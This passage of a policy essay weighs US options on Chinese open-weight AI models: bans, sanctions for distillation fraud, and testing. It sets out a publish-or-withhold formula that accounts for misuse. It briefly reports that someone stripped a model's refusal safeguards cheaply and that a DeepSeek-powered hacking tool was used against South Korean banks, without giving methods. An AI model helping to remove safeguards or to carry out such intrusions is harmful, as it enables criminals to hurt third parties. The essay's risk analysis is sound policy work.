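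The most detailed case for limits is a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the China committee, published by their Republican chairmen on 20 November 2026. It has five main findings. American companies already use Chinese models widely, but much of this use is hard to track. The companies choose these models for their price, flexibility and performance, a combination that American open models don't match. Chinese progress rests partly on abilities extracted from American models. Beijing is using open weights to create dependence. The risks grow as the models improve.

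Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on the leading site for open models over the previous year. The best American open-weight model came tenth in the ranking the House committees used, behind six Chinese models. The committees' chairmen also cite a Forbes report that American data-labelling firms earn about $500 million a year selling training data to Chinese laboratories. If that figure is right, American companies are legally helping Chinese developers while their government worries about distillation.

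The three companies the committees studied show how hard it would be to enforce a limit. Anysphere built Cursor's main model on a Moonshot model, and the public learned of it only because an independent developer recognised Moonshot's model. A government contractor whose programmers used Cursor could have broken a rule against Chinese models without knowing it. The chairmen therefore propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product.

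The chairmen's other proposals, 12 in all, include an American open-weight initiative and regular testing of Chinese models. They would keep Chinese models out of federal systems, federal contract work and the riskiest jobs in critical infrastructure, with a narrow procedure for exceptions, but would not stop Airbnb from using Qwen. According to IANS, DoorDash told investigators that it would need up to six months to replace one deeply embedded model but could switch away from most of the others almost immediately, which suggests that most companies could comply. Easy switching is also a reason to doubt the chairmen's comparison with Huawei.

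Brookings opposes bans on Chinese models and compares them with American tariffs on Chinese electric cars. It says the tariffs left Americans with higher prices, less choice and less innovation, while Chinese carmakers advanced faster everywhere else. The comparison supports the diffusion case fairly well. It may even understate the harm, because companies use models to make other things, so a ban would be closer to a tariff on car parts. However, the comparison does not address the use of models in government software. Brookings also says the security claims have little evidence behind them, but it is discussing bans in general, and this is a weaker objection to keeping Chinese models out of a few sensitive systems.

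Businesses that use the models oppose a ban too. In July, 179 start-ups told the administration that a ban would "function as a tax on intelligence", according to TechCentral.ie's *US v China*. On 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models because they lower costs in many industries (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, objects for a different reason. He says the leading closed laboratories want the government to eliminate their competition. An anonymous source told Axios that those laboratories or their allies bring the administration an idea for banning open models every three to five months. No one has confirmed this, and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman told Axios that he had not taken part in any such conversation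 about Chinese models.

#### Punishing fraud instead of use

Ryan Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, wants the US government to sanction Chinese laboratories for using fraud on an industrial scale to extract American models' abilities, not for being Chinese. He would leave distillation legal. He thinks a ban would be unenforceable, because any paying customer can turn a model's answers into training data. He also thinks it would protect two or three leading laboratories while harming every other American developer.

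He expects this policy to slow Chinese progress but not stop it. He points out that DeepSeek's R1 owed its efficiency mainly to a new training method rather than copying, and that Moonshot did its own work on teams of cooperating agents. So two officials could agree that Moonshot committed fraud but disagree about how much the United States would gain by preventing it.

The evidence of fraud has become stronger since he wrote. On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency said that six leading Chinese developers had run such campaigns, probably with Beijing's knowledge. But putting those developers on the Entity List could also cut off the American firms that use their models, so a penalty for fraud would work much like a ban. Anthropic can avoid that problem with technical measures. According to Zhou, it has stopped users from altering earlier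 parts of a conversation to make it harder to extract the model's reasoning.

### Misuse by people on neither side

An official who wants to monopolise innovation asks what China gains from a release, while one who wants diffusion asks how many firms will use the model. Neither question covers misuse by criminals. A gang that uses the model to empty Americans' bank accounts does harm whether or not the United States is ahead of China, so officials have to weigh misuse separately.

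The rule for a country in a race was to publish when its own gain, δ, exceeds the rival's gain, Δ, multiplied by w, the importance of the rival's progress. With misuse included, the country should publish when

δ − wΔ − M > 0

where M is the additional harm from third parties. M counts only harm that the release makes possible, which is NTIA's marginal risk. If criminals can already download an equally capable model, M is small however dangerous the model is.

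The House Homeland Security Committee cites a recent example in South Korea, where someone broke into several large banks and other financial institutions within a few days in September and October. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. The break-ins harmed institutions in an American ally and gave China no obvious advantage.

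Safeguards don't reduce M much. Bot Mutiny reports that someone cut the rate at which GLM-5.3 refused harmful requests from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6%, for an estimated $4,400. An American open-weight model could lose its safeguards in the same way, yet the chairmen present this as a danger of Chinese models and want the government to help build American ones. An American model of equal ability would be about as useful to the gang, so nationality is the wrong test for this kind of risk.

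Publication also helps people defend themselves, which can make M smaller or negative. The industry letter's signatories argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. This argument is good for computer security, where one repair can protect millions of machines within weeks, but much weaker for biological weapons. If a model enabled someone without training to make a dangerous pathogen, giving hospitals the same model would not protect their patients, and developing and distributing a vaccine would take many months.

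For the most dangerous abilities, M can therefore exceed every benefit of publication. A government that cares only about diffusion, with a w of zero, should then withhold the weights just as a government that wants a monopoly would. Withholding one dangerous model might increase adoption in the long run, since a large attack would make customers and voters less willing to accept AI. This doesn't justify keeping every strong model private, because a model might be excellent at accounting and no help with pathogens. Developers therefore have to test dangerous abilities separately.

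Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) proposes allowing a model onto the American market, whether it is Chinese or not, only if it passed tests for risks in cybersecurity, bioweapons and loss of human control. This has the advantage of treating equally dangerous models alike, but the government could enforce the rule only against companies that host or sell models in the United States. If a Chinese developer published a model that failed, criminals could still download it, while some of the people defending against them would obey the rule and go without it.

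### A six-month-old model

Suppose an American company is deciding in December 2026 whether to publish the weights of its second-best model, which it has sold only through an API since June. Anyone can already download a Chinese model that does the same jobs equally well. This is realistic, since Kimi K3.1 Pro is about three months behind the best closed models by general test scores.

China gains little from the release, because its companies can use K3.1 Pro and its armed forces are already working with Chinese models. According to IANS, the House committees found a July tender for a Chinese military cyber training centre that required DeepSeek, and another project that needed models from four Chinese developers to run on an isolated network. Chinese laboratories might still learn something from studying an unfamiliar model, so Δ isn't quite zero. At home, the release mainly benefits firms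 and agencies that need to hold model weights but won't use Chinese ones. It adds little misuse because comparable models are already available.

Now change one fact, so that no equivalent exists. China gains a model it would otherwise have waited months for, and criminals gain abilities they didn't have. The benefit at home also increases, because even American firms that are happy with Chinese models had nothing this good to download. With invented numbers, the two situations look like this:

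| | Chinese equivalent is public | No equivalent exists |
|---|---|---|
| Gain at home (δ) | 1 | 2 |
| China's gain (Δ) | 0.2 | 3 |
| Additional misuse (M) | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| Result if only diffusion at home matters (w = 0) | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Result if China's gain matters as much (w = 1) | 0.7 | −2.5 |

If an equivalent model were available, both officials would publish. If not, the official who wants a monopoly would refuse, and the one who wants diffusion would narrowly favor publishing. Anyone with a w above about 0.17 would also refuse. If the model could help people make a pathogen and M rose to 5, both officials would withhold it.

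The model is the same age in both columns, so a rule letting companies publish anything older than six months would get one of the cases wrong. The AI Diffusion Rule came closer to the right test by exempting closed models weaker than the best published one. But officials have to apply such a test to each important ability. Moonshot described K3 as comparable to the best American models when it published it, yet a joint American and British assessment put it about six months behind in cybersecurity, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. An American model that matched K3 on ordinary work could have been well ahead of it at breaking into networks.

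Even in the first situation, the company may prefer not to publish, because it would lose some API customers, though fewer than if no free Chinese alternative existed. If the government wants the model released, it may have to pay the company or offer something like the Manhattan Institute's bargain.

Under the second policy, the company can keep renting out the model and give defenders early access to any dangerous abilities, then publish the weights when an equivalent appears. The drawback is that a Chinese developer always publishes first, so programmers who want the newest open model build on the Chinese one. An official who cares about this might want the American company to publish a few weeks before the Chinese release, but would have to guess the date.
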